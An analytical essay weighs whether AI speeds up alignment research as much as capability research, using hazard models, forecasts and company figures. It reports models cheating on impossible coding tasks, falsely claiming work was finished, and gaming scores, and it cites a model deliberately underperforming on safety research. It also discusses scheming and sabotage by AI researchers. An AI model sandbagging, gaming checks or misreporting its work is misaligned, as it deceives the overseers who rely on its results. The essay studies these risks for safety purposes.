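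The larger difference is that an open problem in mathematics already has a statement. Lean can check whether a proof establishes a statement, but not whether the statement captures what people care about. Suppose an AI system proves that a certain training method produces models that never assert what they believe to be false. The proof needs a definition of what a model believes. If that definition misses some of the model's beliefs, or if the model can mislead people by saying only true things, the theorem may be correct and still offer little protection.

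A mathematical result can depend on choosing the right definition. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure to decide whether any given statement of logic is valid. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is none, but first they had to define "mechanical procedure". No proof checker could have verified that they had the right definition. Other mathematicians accepted it because it matched what they had meant all along, and because several very different definitions turned out to be equivalent.

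But the same example shows that the line between solving problems and finding concepts isn't sharp. Hilbert and Ackermann's question led others to the concept needed to answer it. Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, one of Soares's own examples, was also partly an attempt to prove conjectures that André Weil had stated in 1949. An AI system that solves a famous open problem may have to invent new concepts too. A successful proof shows mathematicians that a new concept was useful, but alignment researchers have no equally clear sign, and the low agreement among the experts in *TASTE* suggests that they often can't tell in advance which approach is promising.

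How long one of Soares's 25-year chains would now take depends on how much of it consists of finding the right questions and definitions. If that part still goes at human speed and AI does the rest 50 times as fast, the chain would take 5.4 years if that part makes up a fifth of the original 25 years, and just over 20 years if it makes up four fifths.

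## When faster research adds errors instead of knowledge

A research team can finish a long chain of steps quickly and still reach the wrong conclusion. In the hazard model, safety knowledge includes only what lowers the hazard rate, so a false result adds none, however convincing the paper. False results can also do harm, because a developer who believes them may release a system it would otherwise have held back.

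Four researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) that faster research could add errors instead of knowledge even if the AIs doing it mean well.

### How a safety assessment goes wrong

They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people check the next one. Before each release, people and agents together estimate the probability that the new agent is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the risk in this overall safety assessment is low enough, the developer deploys the agent, which then helps assess its successor.

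If nobody finds a way to align the next agent, the developer knows this and can stop. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about an assessment that wrongly shows a low risk.

Such an assessment depends on fuzzy tasks. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can't write exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, for example, but they reliably know one when they see it. People systematically misjudge other fuzzy tasks, including at least two that the assessment requires. Researchers can't safely put a powerful AI system in a position to do catastrophic harm and watch what it does, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model and experiments on weaker models. One task is to judge how much the results reveal about the powerful system. Another is to combine many uncertain findings into one probability.

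Work that looks well defined can require the same kind of judgement. For example, an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret an ambiguous response.

Other sciences have recovered from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, but they abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, the decisive test of an assessment is to deploy the system, and a mistake could cause a catastrophe before anyone corrected it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, observes that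 alignment researchers have to show that certain failures will never happen, but cannot ethically test a system to the point of failure if that failure could harm a whole civilisation.

Researchers can still use some trial and error with current models and correct many of their mistakes, because misalignment in these models is often easy to catch and the alignment risk is low. The argument applies to conclusions that have to be right the first time, for the first system able to cause a catastrophe.

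### Why AI mistakes may be harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may miss more errors in AI research than in human research.

Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which teaches the systems to avoid errors reviewers notice. Suppose a model's research contains 100 errors and reviewers would catch 80 of them. If training removes those 80, the research is much better, but reviewers won't catch the other 20, and the developer learns nothing about them from a clean review. Some current models also misreport their own work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures from April 2026 showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29 percent of samples that it had finished. People can easily catch a false report when they know the task is impossible, but they don't have this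 advantage with open research problems.

AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher is unlikely to do this. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might notice that a situation is artificial from details that no human reviewer would check.

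The agents' errors may be correlated because copies of one model share parameters and training, and agents trained against the same scoring system pick up its biases. Human reviewers also have their own shared biases.

The volume of AI research makes review harder too. More papers contain more errors in total, and reviewers under pressure to keep up catch fewer of them. A developer could ask an agent to pick out the most important papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice. Errors can also spread between projects. In the weak-to-strong experiment, people supplied the score that the agents tried to raise. If agents also design the scores, one flawed score could produce wrong results in every project that tries to raise it.

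Finally, the arguments for aligning a very capable system may depend on concepts that people can't follow. Reviewers would then have to rely on how often the agent had been right about other things.

These are reasons to expect a problem, but Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how many errors would survive review. Two simple calculations, which are not theirs, show how much that number matters.

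### When a thousand studies count as ten

Suppose N studies estimate the same quantity, such as how often a model deceives its users. Their errors are equally large, and the errors of any two studies have a correlation of ρ. By a standard result in statistics, the average of the N estimates is only as precise as the average of

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent studies. Averaging cancels the errors that differ from study to study, but the error that all the studies share remains.

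| Number of studies | Worth at ρ = 0.01 | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between studies is 0.1, 1,000 studies provide about as much information as ten independent ones. Adding more studies can never raise that equivalent above exactly ten, which is 1 divided by the correlation. Someone who treated the 1,000 studies as independent would report a margin of error about a tenth of the correct size.

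Agents that worked ten times as fast, and so produced 1,000 studies instead of 100, would increase the value of the evidence only from 9.2 to 9.9 independent studies. Halving the correlation to 0.05 would help much more, because the original 100 studies would then be worth 17 independent ones. A developer might reduce the correlation by using models from different companies, or methods that don't rely on the same assumptions.

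Real correlations are less regular than the formula assumes. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two are correlated. The dependence can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at the same time.

They give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming, but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. To use invented numbers, if an assessor starts at a 50 percent probability of scheming and each paper halves the odds, ten independent papers would lower the probability to 0.1 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers show nothing and the probability is still 50 percent, the overall probability is about 5 percent, roughly fifty times as high.

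### The floor under the risk

The same reasoning applies to a whole programme of safety research. Let ε be the probability that all of its work is wrong in a way that nobody notices in time. The probability of catastrophe is then

(1 − ε)(1 − e^(−H)) + ε(1 − e^(−H0))

where H is cumulative hazard if the protection works and H0 is cumulative hazard without it. In the invented example below, H0 is 3, which means a 95 percent chance of catastrophe. Research at normal speed adds 2 units of safety knowledge before the dangerous period begins, and faster research adds proportionally more.

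| Speed of safety research | ε = 0 | ε = 1% | ε = 5% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 33% | 34% | 36% | 40% |
| 2 times | 5.3% | 6.2% | 9.8% | 14% |
| 4 times | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| 10 times | Almost 0 | 1.0% | 4.8% | 9.5% |

The first doubling of speed helps a great deal in every column. Beyond fourfold speed, almost all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the research is wrong, so going faster hardly helps, and the probability of catastrophe can't fall much below ε.

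Going faster can also raise ε. Suppose reviewers can check the work carefully at twice the normal speed, which keeps ε at 1 percent, but have to skim it at four times the normal speed, which raises ε to 10 percent. Going from twice to four times the normal speed then increases the probability of catastrophe from 6.2 to 9.6 percent.

This floor depends on the research failing completely. If an error destroyed only half of the knowledge gained at fourfold speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 5.3 percent instead of 95. A 10 percent chance of such an error would leave the overall probability at 0.6 percent. Protection from several unrelated methods is therefore much safer than the same amount from one. The formula also assumes that false confidence doesn't change what the developer does. If false confidence leads to wider use of a dangerous system, the hazard could be higher than H0.

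A misaligned AI researcher could also sabotage the work deliberately, and its errors would probably be harder to find than honest mistakes.

### Knowledge that loses value

Even correct results may stop being useful. A method that prevents deception in one model may work less well in a stronger model that has learned new ways to deceive. In the versions of Gan's model where knowledge becomes obsolete, the equation for safety knowledge has an extra term:

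dS/dt = σ(F)·y(s) − d·(dF/dt)·S

The constant d sets how much knowledge each gain in capability makes obsolete. Knowledge keeps a fraction e^(−d) of its value over the whole takeoff. If d is ln 2 (about 0.69), half of what a developer knows at the start is still useful at the end.

Protection is exponential in S, so losing half of this knowledge cuts the protection factor by much more than half. In the baseline scenario, the 4.05 units that the final model needs reduce its hazard 57-fold, but half as many would reduce it only about 7.5-fold.

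The loss also makes pauses less valuable. In the baseline, a twelve-month pause at the start, with the freed compute going to safety research, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If only half the knowledge carries over, the same pause lowers it to 31 percent.

Gan also considers a stricter plan, in which the developer spends a year only on safety research and then follows its original development path a year late. During development, it serves no customers and puts all its spare compute into safety research. This plan keeps the hazard rate under the ceiling if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the scenario assumes. If half of the knowledge carries over, research has to be at least 1.07 times as productive, so the plan fails at the assumed productivity. Both comparisons probably understate the loss, because Gan lowers the underlying dangers in the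 version where half carries over so that the chance of catastrophe at full speed stays at 75 percent.

Faster safety research can make up for this kind of loss. A developer that did all its learning on the first model and lost half of that knowledge by the last model would have to learn 8.1 units instead of 4.05. With all compute in safety research, that would take 34 months at the baseline speed and 3.4 months at ten times that speed. This works because the loss in Gan's term is gradual and predictable, so the developer can plan for it. If a new ability makes a whole family of methods useless at once, and nobody notices, the developer is back in the situation that ε describes.

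### Whether people can check the research

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues. He distinguishes between evaluating research by examining the result and by examining the process that produced it. To judge whether a physics textbook is accurate, for example, a reader can check its contents or find out how reliable its authors are. Researchers do both with their colleagues' work, and usually have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to get things right. This evidence is harder to get for an AI system. People can study how the system behaves on problems with known answers and look at its internal workings, but they then have to predict whether it will behave the same way on problems they can't check.

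Conceptual work, such as planning an overall safety strategy, is harder to check than work that experiments can test. Carlsmith thinks the easiest research to check is what he calls "number go up", where a clear score shows whether an idea worked. The Anthropic experiments in 2026 were of this type.

Grading by outcome removes much of the problem because a bad idea usually gets a bad score. But agents can raise a score without solving the task, as some did in April. A person also still has to judge what a high score on today's model implies for a stronger one.

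Progress on work with clear outcomes could help people supervise the rest. Carlsmith suggests using AI researchers to run many experiments on supervision itself. They could test methods that split a difficult judgement into easier ones, or that have two AI systems debate a claim in front of a human judge. He doubts that such methods would let ordinary online workers evaluate a new result in string theory, but the first goal is only to check research at the level of the best human experts.

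Bowkis and colleagues see two gaps in these methods. Experts will still disagree on some of the smaller judgements. Existing methods also assume that the answers are easy to combine, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that are correlated in complicated ways.

Training agents on easier tasks has a similar weakness. An agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests may become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict something other than honesty.

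Developers can partly measure how reliable an agent's judgement is. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on research projects that people completed after the agents' training data ended, so that the correct conclusions are known but the agents haven't seen them. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of an agent's conclusions are wrong, a developer would need about 300 independent test cases without a mistake. Thirty would show only that the error rate is probably below 10 percent. Even 300 correct conclusions wouldn't show that the agent is as reliable about future models that are more capable than any in the test.

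Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build AI researchers as good as the best human experts mainly through empirical work, with people doing most of the remaining conceptual work. He accepts that someone would still have to combine the different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk, which is partly conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a mistake at this step could make the assessment catastrophically wrong even if every individual study is correct. They therefore disagree largely about whether people can combine the evidence well enough for the first generation of AI researchers, before they have much trustworthy AI help.

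Some of Carlsmith's readers thought he trusted experimental checks too much. In the online discussion *can we safely automate alignment research*, one of them said they had found two estimates of how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemicals, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would confirm both numbers. The reader argued that one experiment hadn't measured reabsorption at all, because it relied on an assumption that the researchers probably hadn't noticed. Carlsmith replied that an experiment could test this explanation once somebody had proposed it. The reader answered that people can check a flaw that an AI system points out, but can't check its claim that a paper has no flaws.

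Carlsmith thought capability researchers face much the same difficulty, so it gives little reason to expect alignment research to be harder to automate than theirs. But a hidden flaw in a safety assessment may lead a developer to release a dangerous system, whereas one in a new model design may waste a training run.

Human research is also far from error-free. Navaie examined ten published alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This is a small sample assessed by one person, but it suggests that such checks are uncommon. Automated researchers could make replication much cheaper. But if a copy of the same model repeats the work, it will catch coding errors more reliably than mistaken assumptions that both copies share.

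Because people make mistakes too, automated research can be the safer choice even when it is more likely to be completely wrong. In the invented example above, people working at normal speed with a 5 percent chance of complete failure leave a 36 percent chance of catastrophe. Automated research at four times that speed would do better if its chance of complete failure was below 38 percent. If people had twice as long before the dangerous systems arrived, they could lower the chance of catastrophe to 9.8 percent, and automated research would do better only if its chance of complete failure was below about 10 percent.

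## Does capability research speed up more than safety research?

An AI agent that can run safety experiments can usually run capability experiments too. Suppose developers would need 24 months to reach some dangerous level of capability without AI speeding up research. If AI makes capability research six times as fast (v_C = 6) and safety research three times as fast (v_S = 3), they reach it in four months. By then, safety researchers have done 12 months' worth of work instead of 24. The ratio v_S/v_C, one half here, is the amount of safety research done per unit of capability gained, relative to a world without the speed-up.

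Outside evaluators have estimated v_C for one AI company, but apparently nobody has published an estimate of v_S for any company. Most arguments about the ratio between them therefore start from what makes research easy to speed up.

### A forecast for ten research areas

A forecast posted on the EA Forum in January 2026 predicted the order in which AI would make ten areas of AI research ten times as fast. Five were safety areas: interpretability (the study of models' inner workings), alignment theory, scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems on work that people struggle to judge), AI control (ways to stop a misaligned system from doing harm) and tests for dangerous capabilities. The other five were capability areas: pre-training algorithms, post-training methods, data generation, agent scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act as an agent) and efficiency in training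 and running models.

The forecaster scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 means the factor makes a speed-up easiest. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also scored the areas, and the forecaster's own scores were given five thirds the weight of theirs combined. The table shows the average scores within each group. The last column is a new calculation of how much each factor contributes to the capability areas' lead.

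| Factor | Weight | Safety areas | Capability areas | Contribution to capability's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Routine engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.4 |
| Data to train AI on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.1 |
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.2 |
| More need for labour than for compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.3 |
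| Company incentives | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.3 |

The capability areas average 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21. Agent scaffolding is highest at 7.35, and alignment theory is lowest at 4.04. Pre-training is the exception among the capability areas. At 5.37, it is below three of the five safety areas because it needs so much compute.

These scores rank the areas but don't measure how far apart the speed-ups would be. The forecaster spent about a week on them and asked readers to take the conclusions lightly. Feedback affects the result most. Without that factor, the averages would be nearly equal, at 6.0 and 5.9. Someone who thinks compute is the main constraint could get a tie by raising its weight from 2.5 to about 5.4.

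One reader objected to averaging over the risk of sabotage, because safety research probably falls behind if the AI systems are scheming but might keep up if they aren't. The forecaster agreed that a better model would treat these cases separately, but found that capability research stayed ahead even without the sabotage factor. Based on the published scores, removing that factor would shrink capability research's lead from 1.24 points to 0.94.

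### How easily researchers can measure success

Clear feedback speeds up research in two ways. An agent can see at once whether an idea worked and move on to the next, and developers can use the same feedback to train agents to do that kind of research better. For research on training efficiency, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance is a very clear measure of progress.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues argue that safety research may be harder to accelerate because safety is harder to measure. They point to AI systems that try to hide their misbehaviour. A training method that removes deception may get the same score as one that teaches the model to deceive only when nobody is checking. An agent that tries hundreds of methods will find whichever kind is easier to produce.

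How much this matters depends on how much of each field's work is crisp. Suppose crisp tasks take up 80 percent of the time people spend on capability research but only 40 percent of the time they spend on safety research, with fuzzy tasks taking up the rest. The table applies Amdahl's law to these shares, which are invented.

| Speed-up on crisp tasks | Speed-up on fuzzy tasks | v_C | v_S | v_S/v_C |
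|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 2 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 4 | 7.7 | 5.3 | 0.68 |

If AI gets much better only at crisp tasks, safety research speeds up, but capability research speeds up more. Doubling the speed of fuzzy work speeds up safety research more than a further tenfold gain on crisp tasks does, and it also raises the speed of safety research relative to capability research.

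In a reply to the EA Forum forecast, one commenter expected progress in capability research to become harder to measure too. Once models do well on most tasks that take a person a week, researchers can see further improvement only by testing them on longer tasks, which takes a long time. The commenter made exceptions for efficiency research, which doesn't need such tests because it holds the model's ability constant, and for pre-training, where researchers can quickly measure how well a model predicts text instead.

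Safety researchers already use substitutes for the decisive test, and many of these are quick, so the commenter thought that task length would come to favour safety. It probably would favour v_S, but σ, the knowledge gained per month of work, stays close to zero if a quick test measures the wrong thing.

### Skills that both kinds of research use

The case for roughly equal speed-ups is strongest where capability and safety research are similar. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates empirical, conceptual and direct alignment work because he expects AI to automate them at different times and with different effects.

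Empirical alignment research consists of designing and running experiments once researchers know what they are aiming for. Cotton-Barratt thinks it needs abilities that overlap very heavily with those needed for capability research. An agent that can find a training method to raise a coding score can probably find one to lower a deception score. He concludes that automating this work sooner isn't a priority, since it will happen anyway as AI companies automate their capability research.

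He excludes benchmark design from this category, although he thinks it is often the hardest part of empirical work today. He counts it as conceptual research, along with theory and judgements about what alignment should mean. AI will be slower to automate conceptual research because there is little verifiable signal of progress. The two categories also depend on each other. If people need two months to design a good measure of honesty and another two to find a method that improves honesty, agents that finish the second half in a day cut the project from four months to just over two, which is not quite twice as fast.

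Direct alignment work means making a particular AI system more aligned. Cotton-Barratt compares it to engineering, and empirical research to science. Agents could audit a model's training data, watch the model during training, or give it feedback on its behaviour to learn from. In the most extreme version, he imagines a system that already cares enough about being aligned to think over each update to itself and steer the update towards alignment. Direct alignment work could speed up a great deal, because it can use as much AI labour as a company is willing to pay for, and it could improve as the models do. Letting a system steer its own updates is also the riskiest version, since it is hard to be confident that the system was aligned enough at the start.

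An AI system with similar skill at capability and safety research may still speed up one more than the other if it uses that skill selectively. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure that its model GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed on safety research tasks. One case doesn't show how common this is, but a developer who assumed the model was as strong at safety research as at capability research would have overestimated how much safety work it was doing.

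Safety and capability research can share results as well as skills. The usual example is training on human feedback, which began as alignment research and also made language models far more useful. When a safety result carries over like this, a higher v_S also raises v_C. Gan finds that such spillovers make it harder for a regulator to commit in advance to a fixed share of compute for safety, because they change how soon the dangerous capabilities arrive.

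### Who gets the compute and the staff

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, estimates that safety's share of research compute was 6 percent. The estimate covers 13 to 20 July 2026, when AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic added that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models, so the share doesn't measure the total effort that goes into safety.

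Safety's small share of research compute doesn't by itself lower v_S/v_C. If that share is 6 percent both before and after AI agents arrive, safety and capability research can still speed up equally. The ratio falls if automation shifts resources towards capabilities, which could happen without anyone deciding to neglect safety.

Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 20 of them in safety, and gives safety 6 percent of its compute. It then adds AI agents that do as much work as 1,000 more researchers. If it divides the agents as it divides its compute, safety gains the equivalent of 60 researchers and capability research gains 940. The safety workforce grows fourfold, from 20 to 80, and the capability workforce almost thirteenfold, from 80 to 1,020. To keep the growth equal, the company would have to give safety a fifth of the agents, more than three times its share of compute. The numbers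 are invented, and research speed grows more slowly than the workforce, but a shift towards capability research is plausible wherever safety teams have a larger share of the researchers than of the compute.

Outsiders can't easily check how companies divide their staff. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tried to estimate the safety share from published work. A commenter replied that the important number is safety's share of the work on frontier language models, and that companies publish little of that work. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of research on other sciences, which makes its safety share look smaller.

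Some commitments and proposals would give safety a larger share of resources. Gan lists OpenAI's 2023 pledge to spend 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence, over four years, and a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use. A pledge of a fixed amount of compute can quickly become a small share of the total. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20 percent of its original compute is just over 1 percent of what it has four years later.

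Raising safety's share of research compute to a third would have a lasting effect. If the usual share is 6 percent, Gan's formulas imply that the increase would make safety learning 1.7 times as fast and slow capability research to 84 percent of its speed. Together, these changes would affect the safety knowledge gained per unit of capability as much as doubling v_S/v_C would.

Companies' incentives mostly favour capability research. The EA Forum forecast gave the capability areas an average of 9.1 for incentives and the safety areas 4.0. frmsaul observes that benchmarks for automated capability research already exist and that some data companies sell training tasks for it. He also notes that at least two small data companies specialise in safety research tasks.

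### Where safety research could lead

Capability research has a serious disadvantage too, because it needs large experiments. In the EA Forum forecast, alignment theory scored 10 out of 10 for depending more on labour than on compute, and pre-training scored 2.1.

If waiting for training runs takes up 30 percent of a capability project and 5 percent of a safety project, and AI does everything else 50 times as fast, capability research speeds up by a factor of 3.2 (v_C) and safety research by a factor of 14.5 (v_S), about 4.5 times as much. But if the safety team also has to confirm its results on a frontier model, and the share of its project that AI can't shorten rises to 20 percent, v_S falls to 4.6. If people then have to review the results and that share reaches 40 percent, v_S falls to 2.4 and capability research speeds up more.

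Safety results that a computer can check come closest to keeping the full lead, because they need neither large training runs nor much human review. There is some evidence that AI has sped up this sort of work earlier than the engineering behind more capable models. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked at how records improved over time in seven optimisation problems, including the training of small image and language models, text compression, computer chess and matrix multiplication. None showed a clear acceleration comparable to those in mathematics and in finding software vulnerabilities, even though language models had contributed to records in two of the seven.

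Some safety research resembles mathematics, such as proving limits on what a small network can do, and some resembles the search for vulnerabilities, such as looking for ways around a monitoring system. In these areas v_S could be well above v_C. But the public records are a poor guide to the v_C of AI companies, which keep their best methods secret and don't make most of their progress on small textbook problems. Alignment theory needs the least compute of all ten areas, yet it came last in the EA Forum forecast because it is so hard to tell whether a theory is making progress. A proof checker removes that difficulty only after someone has found the right thing to prove.

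Safety research may also have more easy progress left, since far fewer people have worked on it. Suppose each doubling of the total work done in a field brings one step of progress. A safety field that starts with 1,000 researcher-years of work would gain nearly six steps from another 60,000, while a capability field that starts with 100,000 would gain about three and a half from another million. In this invented example, safety research gains more steps with about 6 percent of the new labour, although a step in one field may be worth more than a step in the other.

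So far there is little sign that capability research is running out of easy progress. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR studied Anthropic's research in 2026 and observed no strong diminishing returns. The EA Forum forecast also left out the possibility that safety problems get harder as models get stronger.

### What AI companies' own numbers show

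The best evidence on v_C comes from that study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

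METR measures progress with a capability index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on this index since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

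*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from these figures that AI's contribution alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. This is the nearest thing to a measured v_C. The result surprised the team, all forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up this large by November 2026 below 4 percent. They stress that a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, since progress also depends on compute.

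The estimate has some serious weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. But he considers the central finding significant, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

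Safety research has no comparable figure. Anthropic's automated alignment experiments gave a rough estimate of a five- to twenty-fold speed-up, but only for crisp tasks with short training runs. By Amdahl's law, v_S for the whole field would reach 1.7 if such tasks had previously taken up 43 to 51 percent of safety researchers' time and nothing else sped up. The ratio at Anthropic could therefore be above or below 1 today, depending on whether such tasks made up more or less than about half of its safety research. If most safety research is fuzzy, the ratio is probably below 1.

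As v_C rises, it gets harder for safety research to match it. If v_C reached 5 and AI did crisp safety tasks 20 times as fast, those tasks would have to make up 84 percent of safety research for v_S to reach 5 too.

OpenAI's figures show that the gains from AI vary widely by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code for running models. Capability and safety research both need someone to monitor training runs, so the agents' success at this probably helps both. Their high failure rate on code for running models suggests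 that even engineering with measurable speed and correctness isn't always easy for AI.

Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, reports that by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This ratio measures how much work the company gives to agents. It doesn't show that research goes 3.1 times as fast, since agents may fail or repeat one another's work. It also isn't broken down to show a separate figure for safety teams.

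### Measuring and raising the speed of safety research

Anthropic has published measurements of how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute, but not of the speed of safety research. To measure automation, it sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude judge how much of each kind of work AI did. By August 2026, Claude was leading about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Separate figures for safety and capability teams would show where automation has gone further, but not which team learns more as a result.

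Anthropic's safety policy has a similar gap. Its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" depends on whether capabilities are advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and whether AI is plausibly the cause. A company could cross this threshold whether or not its safety research had also sped up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, believes Anthropic has already crossed it.

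Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track safety and capability research separately. The cheapest options are to test AI on both kinds of research task and to survey staff on both sides about how much AI helps them. But current tests mostly cover software engineering, and people can misjudge their own productivity. A randomised comparison of people working with and without AI would be more reliable, but companies would need to recruit many experts and find matching tasks. Even then, it would measure only how fast researchers finish their tasks, and their safety results could still be wrong. Companies can check the results of capability research directly by tracking how much compute a given level of performance requires, but nobody has an equally good measure of safety.

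Better benchmarks could help close part of the gap. frmsaul proposes a large one called AISafetyResearchBench, which does not exist yet. Smaller benchmarks cover particular areas, such as AuditBench, which tests techniques for checking a model's alignment. A broad benchmark could show researchers which tasks they can delegate to which models, reveal when a new model is suspiciously bad at safety research, and give companies a ranking to compete on. Helping AI do safety research might also help it do capability research, but frmsaul expects this effect to be small because so much money and talent already go into capabilities.

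Cotton-Barratt's argument implies a different priority. If AI companies are going to automate empirical research anyway, a benchmark of crisp safety tasks mostly speeds up automation that would have come soon, and the scarce effort should go into conceptual research, including benchmarks for it. The disagreement is about how well skill at capability research carries over to safety research. The more it carries over, the less a separate benchmark for crisp safety tasks adds. The GPT-6 Astra case is a reason not to count on skill carrying over, and to have a benchmark that would detect the next such model.

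The EA Forum forecast suggests other ways to raise the ratio. Safety researchers could turn more of their problems into tasks with a clear score, write detailed proposals that agents can carry out, and adopt AI tools early. AI companies could also let safety teams use each new model for a month before anyone uses it for capability research. If a new model arrives every four months and doubles the speed of research, this head start would raise v_S/v_C by about 14 percent. If each model makes research only a fifth faster, the gain would be about 4 percent.

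## What happens to the risk when one or both kinds of research speed up

If capability research and safety research both go twice as fast, dangerous models arrive in half the time, but safety researchers have done just as much work by then. In Gan's hazard model, this lowers the chance of catastrophe somewhat. Speeding up only one kind of research has a much larger effect, lowering the risk if it is safety research and raising it if it is capability research.

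### When both speed up equally

At full speed, Gan's developer reaches the halfway point in capability after 15.1 months. By then it has about 1.30 units of safety knowledge, which cuts the hazard to 27 percent of its unprotected level. If both kinds of research go twice as fast, the developer reaches the halfway point in about 7.5 months with the same 1.30 units. Its safety knowledge at every other level of capability is also unchanged, even if each gain in capability makes some knowledge obsolete.

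Step risk therefore stays the same, while state risk halves because the developer spends half as many months at each level. Gan assumes that the two risks contribute equally to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, or a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Doubling both speeds lowers the cumulative hazard to 0.693 + 0.347 = 1.040, and the chance of catastrophe to 65 percent. At ten times the speed, the chance is 53 percent. It can't fall below 50 percent however fast both kinds of research go, because all of the step risk remains.

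Paul Christiano expected a smaller effect. In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he considered whether it would be good for all AI research, including safety, to go 20 percent faster. He thought it wouldn't matter much for alignment, because it would mostly bring everything forward in time. There would also be side effects that he found hard to reason about, such as how much computing hardware would exist by then and how politics would have changed. The main benefit he saw was to the welfare of people and animals over the next hundred years. Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) reports his earlier view that faster AI progress might leave society less prepared, but that AI might also help with other existential risks. He was then highly uncertain about the overall effect.

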